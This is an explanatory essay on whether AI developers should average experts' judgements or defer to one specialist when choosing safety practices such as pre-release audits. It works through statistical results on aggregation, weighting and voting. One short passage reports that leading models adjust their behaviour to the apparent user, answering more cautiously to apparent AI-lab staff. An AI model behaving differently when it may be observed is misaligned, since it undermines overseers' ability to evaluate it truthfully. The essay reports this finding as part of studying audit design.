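# Aggregating expert judgement or deferring to the best-placed expert when choosing AI safety practices

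## What does it mean to aggregate experts or to defer to one?

Companies that build advanced AI systems have to choose among many ways to reduce their risks, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, filtering its output, or letting outsiders inspect the company's work. Direct evidence about how well these measures work is limited, so the choice rests heavily on the judgement of experts, who disagree. Whoever decides can combine several experts' judgements or follow the expert who seems best placed to know. Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers have long studied the choice between these two approaches, mostly on questions far from AI.

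An outside audit is a good example. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a third party's rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois is the first US state with such a rule, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. When a developer releases a new model, it must say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing the risk, but the Act does not require them to take part. The developer still decides whether an audit should come before a given release.

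Suppose a developer facing that decision asks five experts. Two say the audit should come first and three say it need not. One of the two in favour has spent a career testing the safeguard this model depends on, a filter that blocks requests for help building weapons. The developer will release the model now if it follows the majority, but will commission the audit and wait if it defers to the specialist.

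Choosing a specialist can also be difficult, because specialists disagree. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour in situations it could not recognise as tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, is unconvinced by random sampling because it does not reveal new problems before they occur. A developer would commission a different audit depending on which of them it followed.

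### The terms

A *safety practice* is a policy, test, safeguard or organisational rule, such as an audit or a filter, meant to reduce the risk from an AI system. *Aggregation* means combining several people's judgements into one by a stated rule, such as an average or a vote. *Deference* means adopting another person's judgement in place of one's own or the group's.

Deferring to one expert is formally the same as taking a weighted average in which that expert gets all the weight. A weighted average multiplies each answer by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and sums the results. Suppose the five experts estimate how many of every 100 dangerous requests get past the filter, and the specialist answers 10 while the others answer 5, 8, 15 and 2. With equal weights of one fifth, the average is 8. If the specialist gets half the weight and the others get an eighth each, it is 8.75. If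 the specialist gets all the weight, it is 10.

Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, call schemes that weight experts equally egalitarian and those that weight them unequally differential. They add that letting one member decide is normally unacceptable if the aim is for every member's view to count, but may be acceptable if the aim is the truth and that member is by far the most competent.

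### Four judgements inside one choice

"Should the audit come first?" sounds like one question, but an expert who answers it has made several judgements on the way.

An estimate of how often the filter fails is a factual estimate, because the failure rate exists whether or not anybody knows it, and enough testing would reveal it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found, for example, that sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts still got past models' safeguards about half the time.

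Experts can answer the question "How likely is serious harm if the model is released without an audit?" with a probability, but the harm must be defined precisely enough that people can later agree on whether it happened. The Illinois General Assembly's definition of catastrophic risk includes a usable threshold: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If an expert estimates a 3 percent chance of an incident that size by the end of 2028, others can check the forecast.

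To judge whether the money for the audit would do more good if the developer spent it on longer internal testing, an expert has to rank the practices. A ranking doesn't show how much better one practice is than another. Two experts may both rank the audit first, even though one thinks it would halve the risk and the other thinks it would barely reduce it. A ranking also needs a criterion, because the practice that reduces risk most may not be the one that reduces it most per dollar.

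Whether the smaller risk is worth a two-month delay is a value judgement, and no test of the filter will settle it. It is easy to make a value judgement as part of a technical one without noticing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have an independent organisation decide whether a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* quotes the bill's standard as "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk." An auditor can examine the protocols, but skill in testing models gives an auditor no special authority on how much catastrophic risk the public should accept. Developers have not settled that question either. Bengio and colleagues found that developers' published safety frameworks lack clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk.

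A plain vote does not show any of this. Suppose the developer considers more than 4 failures in 100 too many, and asks the five experts for their reasons as well as their verdicts.

| Expert | Estimated failures per 100 | Too many? | If too many, audit first? | Audit first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 8 | Yes | No | No |
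| Fourth | 15 | Yes | No | No |
| Fifth | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | | Yes, 4 to 1 | Yes, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 |

Although each expert's views are consistent, the majority views contradict each other. Most of the experts think the filter fails too often, and most think a filter that fails too often should be audited, yet most vote against the audit. The two experts who deny that such a filter should be audited may also have different reasons. Perhaps the third expert thinks auditors would get too little access to find the fault, which is a factual claim, while the fourth thinks an audit is not worth the delay, which is a value judgement.

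Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. As Martini and Sprenger recount, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can accept every consistent set of individual views, treat all members alike, settle each proposition by the same test applied only to the opinions on that proposition, and always deliver a consistent result. The developer therefore has to decide what the panel votes on. The audit goes ahead if the experts vote on the reasons and the conclusion is derived from them, but not if they vote on the conclusion directly.

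### Scoring an estimate and a forecast

Whether a panel or a specialist is more accurate depends on how one measures accuracy. For numerical estimates, the usual measure is squared error, which is the difference between the estimate and the true value, multiplied by itself. Suppose later testing shows that 6 dangerous requests in 100 get past the filter. The specialist, who estimated 10, missed by 4 and has a squared error of 16. The fourth expert, who estimated 15, missed by 9 and has a squared error of 81.

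Squaring makes large misses count for much more than small ones, which can change who is judged more accurate. If one person misses by 1 on one question and by 9 on another, and a second person misses by 6 on both, the first has the smaller total miss (10 against 12) but the second has the smaller total squared error (72 against 82). Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, use squared error and warn that a different measure, such as the size of the miss, can change their conclusions.

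The Brier score applies the same idea to probabilities. The event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the squared gap between that number and the forecast. Say the specialist gives a 20 percent chance of a serious incident within a year. If the year passes quietly, the score is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. If an incident occurs, the gap is 0.8 and the score is 0.64. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. (Some researchers add the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles all these numbers.)

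A single Brier score is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. For example, an incident might have a true chance of 20 percent a year, with a specialist who forecasts 20 percent and a rival who forecasts 5 percent. In four years out of five, on average, nothing happens and the rival gets the better (lower) score, 0.0025 against 0.04. The specialist does better only when scores are averaged over many forecasts, at about 0.16 against 0.18.

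### Which expert does the crowd beat?

In the filter example, the true failure rate was 6 in 100 and the panel's average estimate was 8, giving a squared error of 4. Whether that is better than "the expert" depends on which of three people the term refers to.

The *average member* is an expert picked at random from the panel. The five squared errors are 16, 1, 4, 81 and 16, so a random pick gives 23.6 on average, and the panel does far better. The *best member in hindsight* is whoever turns out to be most accurate. That is the second expert, whose squared error of 1 is lower than the panel's. The *selected expert* is the person chosen in advance as most likely to be accurate. This developer would have picked the specialist, whose squared error of 16 is higher than the panel's, but the panel would have done worse than the selected expert if the developer had picked the second expert.

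Only the average member and the selected expert are available to somebody with a decision to make. Nobody can hire the best member in hindsight, because nobody knows who that is until the decision is past. Davis-Stober and colleagues build this into their definition. They call a crowd wise if

E[(C − Y)²] ≤ E[(P − Y)²],

where E means the average over repeated cases, Y is the true value, C is the crowd's weighted average and P is the judgement of one member drawn by chance. The probabilities of drawing each member are fixed beforehand. If they are all equal, P stands for the average member. If one member has probability 1, P stands for a selected expert. No setting of them gives the best member in hindsight on each question.

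Popular statements of "the crowd beats the expert" vary in which of these people they compare the crowd with. The abstract of *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) makes two claims: that an average opinion is typically more accurate than most of the individual estimates, and that it often beats the person whom the group perceives as most knowledgeable. The first claim is about ordinary members, and it could be true even if every good expert in the crowd beat the average. The second is about a selected expert. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford discusses Francis Galton's 1907 report on 787 guesses at the weight of an ox and makes a stronger claim, that in such situations the average can beat even the best individual. A reader who meets all three claims under the heading "wisdom of crowds" may take evidence for the first as evidence for the third.

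The meaning of "better than the best expert" also depends on the number of questions. It is a much weaker claim about a long series of questions than about each question separately. In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, the crowd's answer ranked at about the 65th percentile of individuals on single questions and at about the 85th across a whole topic. It ranked higher across a topic because even the best individuals occasionally did badly, and the person who did best on one question often didn't do best on the next.

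These comparisons don't apply to the value judgement, because there is no true answer to measure errors against. A panel that votes on whether a delay is worthwhile may be more representative than one specialist, or easier for others to accept, but it cannot be more accurate.

### Why so few outcomes can score judgements about AI safety

A developer can test its own filter and get a failure rate, but the rate its own staff measure may not hold for people outside the company. Transluce reported in August 2026 that leading models adapt their behaviour to the person they appear to be dealing with. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but that answers tended to be more cautious when that person seemed to work at an AI lab.

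Estimates of the probability of serious harm are much harder to score, because such harm is rare. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 5 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 percent if the first expert is right and about 60 percent if the second is, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence about which expert is right. Yet a fivefold difference in risk could easily determine whether an audit is worth its price.

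Practices are also hard to rank because nobody sees what would have happened under the alternative. If a developer commissions an audit and no harm follows, the audit may have prevented harm or there may have been none to prevent. Comparing many developers would help if they all did the same thing, but "audit" does not yet have a single meaning. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Six large AI and chip companies committed to outside audits in a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, but according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test.

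The systems also change faster than the evidence builds up. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the gap in evidence on how safeguards perform in real use to this pace, which leaves little time to test them under realistic conditions or collect data systematically. They also cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes.

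Some of this should improve. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 72 hours, and state officials must produce an anonymised summary by January 2029. But the individual reports will be exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders will still find it hard to match an incident to the practices of the company that had it. Much of the research on crowds and experts has instead used questions whose answers are soon known, such as the weight of an ox or next quarter's unemployment rate.

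## Why can an average beat the best expert?

When two experts err in opposite directions, their errors partly cancel in the average. In the filter example, 6 of every 100 dangerous requests got through. The second expert answered 5 and the third answered 8, so their average is 6.5, which is closer to the truth than either answer.

Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this pattern *bracketing*, because the two judgements lie on either side of the truth. Averaging helps much less without it. For example, the specialist (10) and the fourth expert (15) both guessed too high, by 4 and by 9. Their average of 12.5 is too high by 6.5, which is also the average error from picking one of the two at random. Averaging two judgements therefore gives a smaller error than a random pick does on average if they bracket the truth, and the same error if they don't. Larrick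 and Soll found in their experiments that many people don't see this, and believe the average of two judges is only as accurate as the average judge.

Even when two experts' estimates bracket the true value, their average can be worse than the better expert's estimate. If the better expert misses by a and the other misses by a larger amount, b, in the opposite direction, their average misses by (b − a)/2, which is smaller than a only if b is less than three times a. The specialist was 4 too high and the second expert 1 too low, so their average of 7.5 misses by 1.5, which is more than the second expert's error of 1.

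Over several questions, the average of two experts' estimates can beat both experts even if it is never the closest answer. Suppose expert A is 1 too high on the first question and 5 too high on the second, while expert B is 5 too low and then 1 too low. On each question, the average misses by 2 and one of the experts misses by only 1. But each expert's misses add up to 6, while the average's add up to 4.

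### How disagreement lowers the panel's error

For a panel of any size, an exact identity links the error of the average to the disagreement among its members. Let y be the true value, x₁ to xₙ the n judgements and c their average. Then

(c − y)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − c)².

The left side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the members, and the second is the spread of their judgements around their own average. Writing each member's error as (xᵢ − c) + (c − y) and squaring it gives (xᵢ − c)² + (c − y)² + 2(xᵢ − c)(c − y). The last term sums to zero over the panel because deviations from an average add up to zero. Dividing the remaining sum by n and rearranging gives the identity.

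In the filter example, the five experts' average squared error was 23.6. Their deviations from the average of 8 are 2, −3, 0, 7 and −6, so the spread is (4 + 9 + 0 + 49 + 36)/5, or 19.6. Subtracting 19.6 from 23.6 leaves 4, the panel's squared error.

Since the spread can never be negative, the panel's average does at least as well by this measure as a randomly chosen member does in expectation. It beats a particular member only if the spread is larger than that member's advantage over the average member. The specialist's squared error was 16, an advantage of 7.6, so the panel's spread of 19.6 was enough to beat the specialist. The second expert's squared error was 1, an advantage of 22.6, so that expert beat the panel.

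Disagreement doesn't help if it comes from a worse answer. If a sixth expert joins the panel and answers 38, the spread rises from 19.6 to about 141, but the experts' average squared error rises from 23.6 to about 190, so the panel's own squared error rises from 4 to 49.

### Correlated errors put a floor under the panel's error

The identity describes one set of answers after the truth is known. Someone deciding whether to convene a panel needs to know how large the panel's error will typically be, which depends on how correlated the experts' errors are.

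Suppose ten experts estimate how often a filter would fail against a new kind of attack. None of them leans high or low on average, but each expert's errors have a standard deviation, or typical size, of 20 percentage points. The square of the standard deviation is the variance, here 400, which for an expert with no bias equals the expected squared error. The *error correlation*, r, measures how closely two experts' errors rise and fall together. It is 0 if knowing one expert's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the errors always rise and fall in exact proportion.

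If s is the standard deviation and r is positive, one can split each expert's error into a part that everybody shares, with variance rs², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging does nothing to the shared part, but it divides the variance of the private part by the number of experts. The variance of the panel's average is therefore

rs² + (1 − r)s²/n = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With ten experts and r = 0.3, the shared part contributes 120 to the variance of the panel's average and the private part contributes 280/10 = 28, for a total of 148. The average therefore has a standard deviation of √148, or about 12.2. An unbiased expert working alone needs a standard deviation below 12.2 to beat this panel, whose members each have a standard deviation of 20.

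| Panel size | Variance if r = 0 | Variance if r = 0.3 | Variance if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 200 | 260 | 320 |
| 5 | 80 | 176 | 272 |
| 10 | 40 | 148 | 256 |
| 100 | 4 | 123 | 242 |
| No limit | 0 | 120 | 240 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from one expert to five removes more than half of the expected squared error, but going from ten to a hundred removes very little. The panel's variance stays above 120 however large it gets, so an unbiased expert with a standard deviation of 10 (a variance of 100) would beat it.

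A correlated panel of n experts is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. That is about 2.7 for these ten, and never more than 3.3 however large the panel grows at the same correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached this kind of result for information sources in general. A dependent set is equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources, and the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

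Correlated errors make bracketing rarer. If errors are normally distributed, two unbiased experts bracket the truth half the time when their errors are independent, about 40 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.3, and about 30 percent at 0.6.

Davis-Stober and colleagues found that a crowd gains most over its members when their judgements correlate negatively, so that one tends to be high when another is low. If two experts each have a standard deviation of 20, the variance of their average is 200 when they are independent, but only 100 when their correlation is −0.5. A less accurate expert can therefore be the better addition if their errors are less correlated with those of the existing experts. Suppose a developer has one adviser with a standard deviation of 10. Adding a second who is equally accurate, but whose errors correlate at 0.9 with the first adviser's, lowers the variance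 from 100 to 95. Adding one with a standard deviation of 15 and independent errors lowers it to about 81.

### A shared bias

So far the experts' errors have averaged out to zero over many questions. Now suppose that all ten have relied on the same published tests, which used weak attacks, so that everyone's estimate is on average 10 points too low. This is a *shared bias*, and averaging passes it on in full. The expected squared error of the panel is its variance plus the square of its bias:

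148 + 10² = 248.

An unbiased specialist with a standard deviation of 15 has an expected squared error of 225, which is lower than the biased panel's. The same specialist would do worse than the unbiased panel, whose expected squared error is 148. The specialist and the panel have equal expected squared error when the panel's bias is about 8.8 points.

Adding members hardly helps the panel here, because the shared part of the variance and the squared bias make up 220 of the 248. The panel would need 57 members to get below 225. In this example, the case for deferring depends on the specialist knowing something that corrects the others' mistake, not on skill alone. If the specialist had relied on the same tests and shared the bias of 10, the expected squared error would be 225 + 100 = 325, and the ten-member panel would win again.

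Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, notes that information the judges share can bias their average even if the crowd is large and skilled. Biases that point in different directions, however, partly cancel. Klein and Sprenger, in *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013), give the example of an environmentalist and a company employee who assess the damage an industrial project would do to a habitat. Both may be honest and have the same information, yet their estimates will usually differ significantly. A panel that includes both may come closer to the true damage than one drawn entirely from either side.

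### How sure must one be of the expert?

Davis-Stober and colleagues combine variance, correlation and bias in a single condition. Let wᵢ be the weight a crowd gives to member i, bᵢ that member's bias and sᵢ² that member's variance. Let pᵢ be the probability that somebody looking for a single expert would pick member i. When the experts are estimating a fixed quantity, the crowd does at least as well as the pick if

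(Σ wᵢbᵢ)² + Var(C) ≤ Σ pᵢ(bᵢ² + sᵢ²),

where Var(C) is the variance of the crowd's weighted average, including the effect of all the correlations. (If the quantity itself varies, as in forecasting, there are further terms that reward judges whose answers move with the outcome.)

The condition is useful because the probabilities on its right-hand side account for the risk of picking the wrong person. The unbiased panel of ten had a variance of 148. A specialist with a standard deviation of 12 has a variance of 144, which is slightly better. But if the developer might mistake an ordinary expert, with a variance of 400, for the specialist, it should expect a variance of 144q + 400(1 − q), where q is the chance of picking correctly. This is below the panel's 148 only if q is above 98 percent. Even for a much better specialist, with a standard deviation of 10, q has to be above 84 percent.

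Davis-Stober and colleagues write in their abstract that one would have to select a highly skilled judge "nearly deterministically", or with near certainty, before expecting that judge to beat a simple average. They allow an exception for some intellective tasks, in which a group can tell for certain who is right. If one member of a group finds the flaw in a proof and can show it to the rest, averaging that member's answer with the others' would make it worse.

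They also show that some weighted average, fixed in advance, always does at least as well as the pick. This follows from the identity. If each member's weight equals their probability of being picked, the weighted average's expected error is the pick's expected error minus the weighted spread. A developer that is 70 percent confident in one adviser and 30 percent confident in another does better, on average, by weighting their estimates 70 to 30 than by picking one adviser at random with those odds.

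Even when an expert is known to be better than the panel, combining the two can be more accurate than relying on the expert alone. If the errors of the specialist with a variance of 144 correlate at 0.3 with those of the panel's average, an equal mix of the two has a variance of about 95, well below that of either alone.

A crowd can be more accurate than its individual members without being accurate in absolute terms. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which Simmons and colleagues had given people information that made their predictions more biased. The crowd's predictions were not particularly good, but they were better than the individuals' predictions in every condition.

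### Giving better experts more weight

There are many choices between weighting experts equally and deferring fully to one. Klein and Sprenger begin with unbiased, independent experts, for whom the expected squared error of a weighted average is Σ cᵢ²sᵢ², where cᵢ is the weight of expert i and sᵢ is the standard deviation of that expert's error. The best weights are proportional to 1/sᵢ², so an expert with half the standard deviation of another should get four times the weight.

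In one example, a specialist's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and those of four colleagues have a standard deviation of 20 each. The best weights are one half for the specialist and one eighth for each colleague, which give an expected squared error of 50. Equal weights give 68, and the specialist alone gives 100. A plain average of all five therefore does better than the specialist, even though the specialist is twice as precise as anyone else.

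In practice nobody knows the standard deviations exactly, and the useful part of Klein and Sprenger's analysis concerns weights that are only roughly right. They prove that unequal weights beat equal ones under either of two conditions:

- The more accurate of any two experts gets at least as much weight as the other, and the ratio of their weights is no larger than under the best weights.
- Every expert's weight lies somewhere between an equal share and that expert's best weight.

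The second condition can hold even if the weights put some of the experts in the wrong order. Both conditions cover weights that favour the better experts too little, but not weights that favour them too much. In the example, they guarantee a gain as long as the specialist's weight is above 20 percent and no higher than 50 percent, with the colleagues sharing the rest equally. Past 50 percent the error rises again. At 80 percent it is back to 68, the same as for equal weights, and above that the developer would have done better with equal weights.

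Bias changes the comparison only if it differs between experts. If all five have a bias of 10, every option's expected squared error rises by 100 and the advantage of the best weights stays at 18. But if only the specialist is biased, by 20 points, giving the specialist half of the weight produces a bias of 10 and an expected squared error of 150, compared with 4 and 84 under equal weights. In general, according to Klein and Sprenger, unequal weights do worse than equal weights if their squared bias is larger by more than the variance of the plain average.

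Weighting can still help when experts' errors are correlated. Among unbiased experts, weights that meet one of the two conditions still beat equal weights if no errors are negatively correlated and the better experts' errors are less correlated with their colleagues' than the weaker experts' are. This might be true of a specialist who runs original tests while the others read the same summaries, but it would not be true of a leading figure whose views everyone else has absorbed.

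Klein and Sprenger also consider experts who set their own weights by comparing themselves with a typical colleague. As long as they judge their own precision correctly, the group is more accurate the more highly they rate that colleague. Experts who overrate themselves relative to the group usually make the group less accurate.

All of these results compare weights with experts' true accuracies, which have to be estimated from past judgements. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting more wisdom from the crowd*, conclude that no weighted average is guaranteed to beat the simple average. But with enough past judgements from each expert, one can be reasonably confident that a weighted average will do better.

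### Majority votes on yes-or-no questions

When experts answer only yes or no, a group can take a majority vote instead of an average, and the majority can outvote the members who are wrong. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how reliable such a vote is. His jury theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

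Suppose three judges are each right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. For n voters who are each right with probability p, one adds up the chances of every possible correct majority:

P = Σ (n choose h) pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, for h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

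If independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority vote of five is right 68 percent of the time. Seventeen of them are as good as one judge who is right 80 percent of the time, and a hundred and one are right about 98 percent of the time.

If each judge is right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse, and adding judges makes the majority less likely to be correct. With seventeen independent judges who are each right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 20 percent of the time. Experts could easily be right less than half the time on a question where the obvious answer is wrong.

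*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports that when competence varies, the accuracy of a very large group's majority depends on whether average competence is above one half. The average can mislead in a small group. In one of the paper's examples, one member is always right and two are each right 28 percent of the time. Their average competence is 52 percent, but the majority is right only 48 percent of the time.

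### How much should a better judge's vote count?

When all votes count equally, several poor judges can outvote a good one. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) shows how many votes a better judge should have if the judges are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand.

The derivation uses odds, meaning the probability of an answer being right divided by the probability of it being wrong. If a judge who is right with probability p votes yes, the odds in favour of yes are multiplied by p/(1 − p). For a judge who is right 80 percent of the time this factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and for one who is right 60 percent of the time it is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Independent votes multiply together, and the group should choose the side with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so choosing the larger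 product is the same as holding a vote in which each judge has the weight

w = log(p/(1 − p)).

With natural logarithms, the better judge's weight is 1.386 and each weaker judge's is 0.405, so the better judge's vote counts as much as about 3.4 weaker votes. If three weaker judges all disagree with the better one, their combined factor is 1.5³, or about 3.4, which is less than the better judge's 4, so the better judge should prevail. Four weaker judges have a combined factor of about 5.1 and should win.

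A weighted vote can be only slightly more accurate than the better judge alone. In a group of the better judge and four weaker ones, a simple majority is right 75 percent of the time, the better judge alone is right 80 percent of the time, and the weighted vote is right 80.5 percent of the time. In the weighted vote, the weaker judges overrule the better judge only when all four agree.

A weighted vote has a larger advantage over the best expert when the group has more than one good judge. Shapley and Grofman consider a group in which two members are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent. Either of the best members alone scores 90 percent and a simple majority scores 87.7 percent, but a vote that gives the better members more weight scores 92.7 percent. The weighted vote follows the two best members when they agree and uses the other three to break the tie when they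 don't.

Whether a group should defer to its best member or take a vote can depend on fairly small differences in skill. If three members are right 55, 60 and 70 percent of the time, the best rule is to follow the third, because a majority would be right only 67 percent of the time. If the first member's score rises from 55 to 65 percent, a simple majority becomes the best rule and is right 72 percent of the time. In a group of three, the majority beats the best member if the weights of any two members add up to more than the weight of the third, a simple test that *Are two better than one* describes as well known.

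A judge who is right exactly half the time gets zero weight, because the vote carries no information, and one who is right less often than that gets negative weight. A judge who is right 40 percent of the time is as informative as one who is right 60 percent of the time, provided everybody knows to reverse the vote.

### When votes are correlated

A secret ballot prevents voters from copying one another but doesn't make them independent in Condorcet's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that push votes in the same direction, such as shared evidence, methods and concepts. If the shared evidence is misleading, it misleads many voters at once.

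Suppose that in three cases out of four the evidence points the right way and each judge has a 70 percent chance of being right. In the fourth case the evidence is misleading and the chance is 30 percent. Each judge is still right 60 percent of the time, as before, but a majority vote of seventeen judges is now right 73 percent of the time instead of 80. Adding more judges can't raise this above 75 percent, the share of cases in which the evidence points the right way. A single judge who is right 80 percent of the time, perhaps because of access to different evidence, would be right more often than the majority of a group of any size.

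Following a leader can do even more damage. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, every member of a large group would be right 60 percent of the time when voting independently, but each has a 20 percent chance of copying one opinion leader, who is also right 60 percent of the time. When the leader is wrong, only 60 percent of the remaining 80 percent vote correctly, which is 48 percent of the group and just short of a majority. The group is therefore wrong whenever its leader is, so even thousands of votes are no more accurate than the leader's alone. If fewer than a sixth of the members copied the leader, the majority could still be right when the leader was wrong.

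Dependence does not always do this much harm. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a suitable voting rule still leads a large group to the right answer if the average covariance between voters (how far their votes move together) becomes small as the group grows. A society of many separate clusters could meet this condition, while one where everybody reads the same newspaper might not. For smaller groups, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs that are correlated inside but independent of one another, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then giving each bloc a single log-odds weight. Five experts from one laboratory would then together get the weight of one fairly reliable judge.

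This requires some knowledge of who is correlated with whom. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) consider a decision-maker who understands each source of information on its own but knows nothing about how the sources are related. They look for the strategy that gives the best result under the worst possible correlation. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, such a strategy uses one source and ignores the others. A developer deciding whether to commission an audit before release is close to this situation if all that matters is whether the filter is safe.

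It is a serious argument for deference, but it assumes that the decision-maker cares only about the worst case and already knows how reliable each expert is. For more complicated decisions, de Oliveira and colleagues find that the best strategy does combine sources, although the decision itself limits how many the strategy needs.

The answer is different for numerical forecasts, partly because the comparison is different. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) also look for a worst-case guarantee, but for someone who sees only the experts' forecasts and doesn't know which expert knows most. They calculate how much a person with all the experts' information would improve on an uninformed guess, then measure what share of that improvement each method guarantees. With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees 20 percent and averaging about 34 percent.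 No other method could guarantee more than 36 percent.

Their result assumes, roughly, that each further expert's information adds less than the one before. Suppose a filter fails only when exactly one of two settings is on, and each setting independently has a 50 percent chance of being on. One expert knows the first setting and another knows the second. Each can only say that the chance of failure is 50 percent, so the average is also 50 percent, whether or not the filter will fail. Neither averaging their forecasts nor deferring to one of them would help, but they could work out whether the filter will fail by telling each other what they know.

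## Can the best expert be picked out in advance?

In the mid-2000s the Wall Street Journal surveyed about 50 economists twice a year and ranked them by the accuracy of their forecasts. Sung Won Sohn came first for the second half of 2005, but for the first half of 2006 Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation. A company planning its investments in January 2006 could reasonably have followed Sohn alone because of the first-place ranking, and it would have relied on forecasts that were less accurate than most of the panel's.

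Sohn may still have been skilled, since good forecasters also have bad half-years. But following a selected expert only makes sense if the experts differ in skill, the better ones stay better, and some visible sign identifies them beforehand. In a panel of 50 equally skilled forecasters, someone still comes first each time, and that person is no more likely than anyone else to come first again.

### When does choosing beat averaging?

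In *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009), the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick worked out when someone given two judges' opinions should choose one and when they should average the two. The answer depends on how much the judges differ in accuracy, how likely the person is to spot the better judge, and how much the judges' information overlaps.

Suppose a developer has two unbiased advisers whose errors are independent, with standard deviations of 10 and 20. The average of their estimates has an expected squared error of 125, compared with 100 for the better adviser and 400 for the worse one. Choosing one adviser therefore beats averaging only if the developer has more than a 92 percent chance of choosing the better one.

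| Standard deviations of the two advisers | Error correlation | Expected squared error of the average | Chance of choosing correctly needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 15 | 0 | 81 | Impossible |
| 10 and 15 | 0.6 | 126 | 79% |
| 10 and 20 | 0 | 125 | 92% |
| 10 and 20 | 0.6 | 185 | 72% |
| 10 and 30 | 0 | 250 | 81% |
| 10 and 30 | 0.6 | 340 | 70% |

When two advisers' errors are independent, even a developer who always picks the more accurate adviser does worse than one who averages their estimates, unless one adviser's error variance is more than three times the other's. Choosing one adviser becomes more attractive when the two share much of their information, because their errors then cancel less. Soll (2013) describes the same trade-off for larger groups. Following one expert can do well when the members' skills vary widely, but the developer still has to identify one of the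 better judges.

Most people rely on a single estimate more often than this would justify. In Soll and Larrick's experiments, participants who could combine their own estimate with another person's chose one of the two about half the time and averaged them about a fifth of the time.

### Why averaging looks worse than it is

One reason is the belief, which Larrick and Soll documented in 2006, that an average is only as accurate as the average judge. People who think so are averaging the sizes of the errors instead of the estimates. If one adviser misses by 10 and another by 20, their average misses by 15 only if both err in the same direction. A league table of forecasters usually shows how far each one missed but not in which direction, so a reader can't see how much of the error would have cancelled.

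Soll demonstrates the effect in class by asking how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a 1.5-litre bottle. The answer is $69. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* reports that one student's guess misses by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35 and the average of three by $30. If averaging only gave average performance, the error would be $45 in all three cases. The average of the whole class was $70.

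Disagreement among experts can also make people rely on them less. In an experiment that Fuqua School of Business describes, participants imagined owning a retail company and having four consultants predict its value. Participants who saw only the consultants' fields of expertise relied more on a diverse group, but those who saw only the predictions relied more on consultants who gave similar answers. Averaging helps most when the answers differ.

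### Are some people reliably better?

Individuals can beat crowds more often than the reputation of crowds suggests. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. On single questions, the crowd ranked at about the 65th percentile, so roughly a third of individual answers were closer to the truth. Many of those were lucky, but about 15 percent of participants still beat the crowd across all 20 questions on a topic. The experiment identified these participants only in hindsight and did not test whether anybody could have picked them out beforehand.

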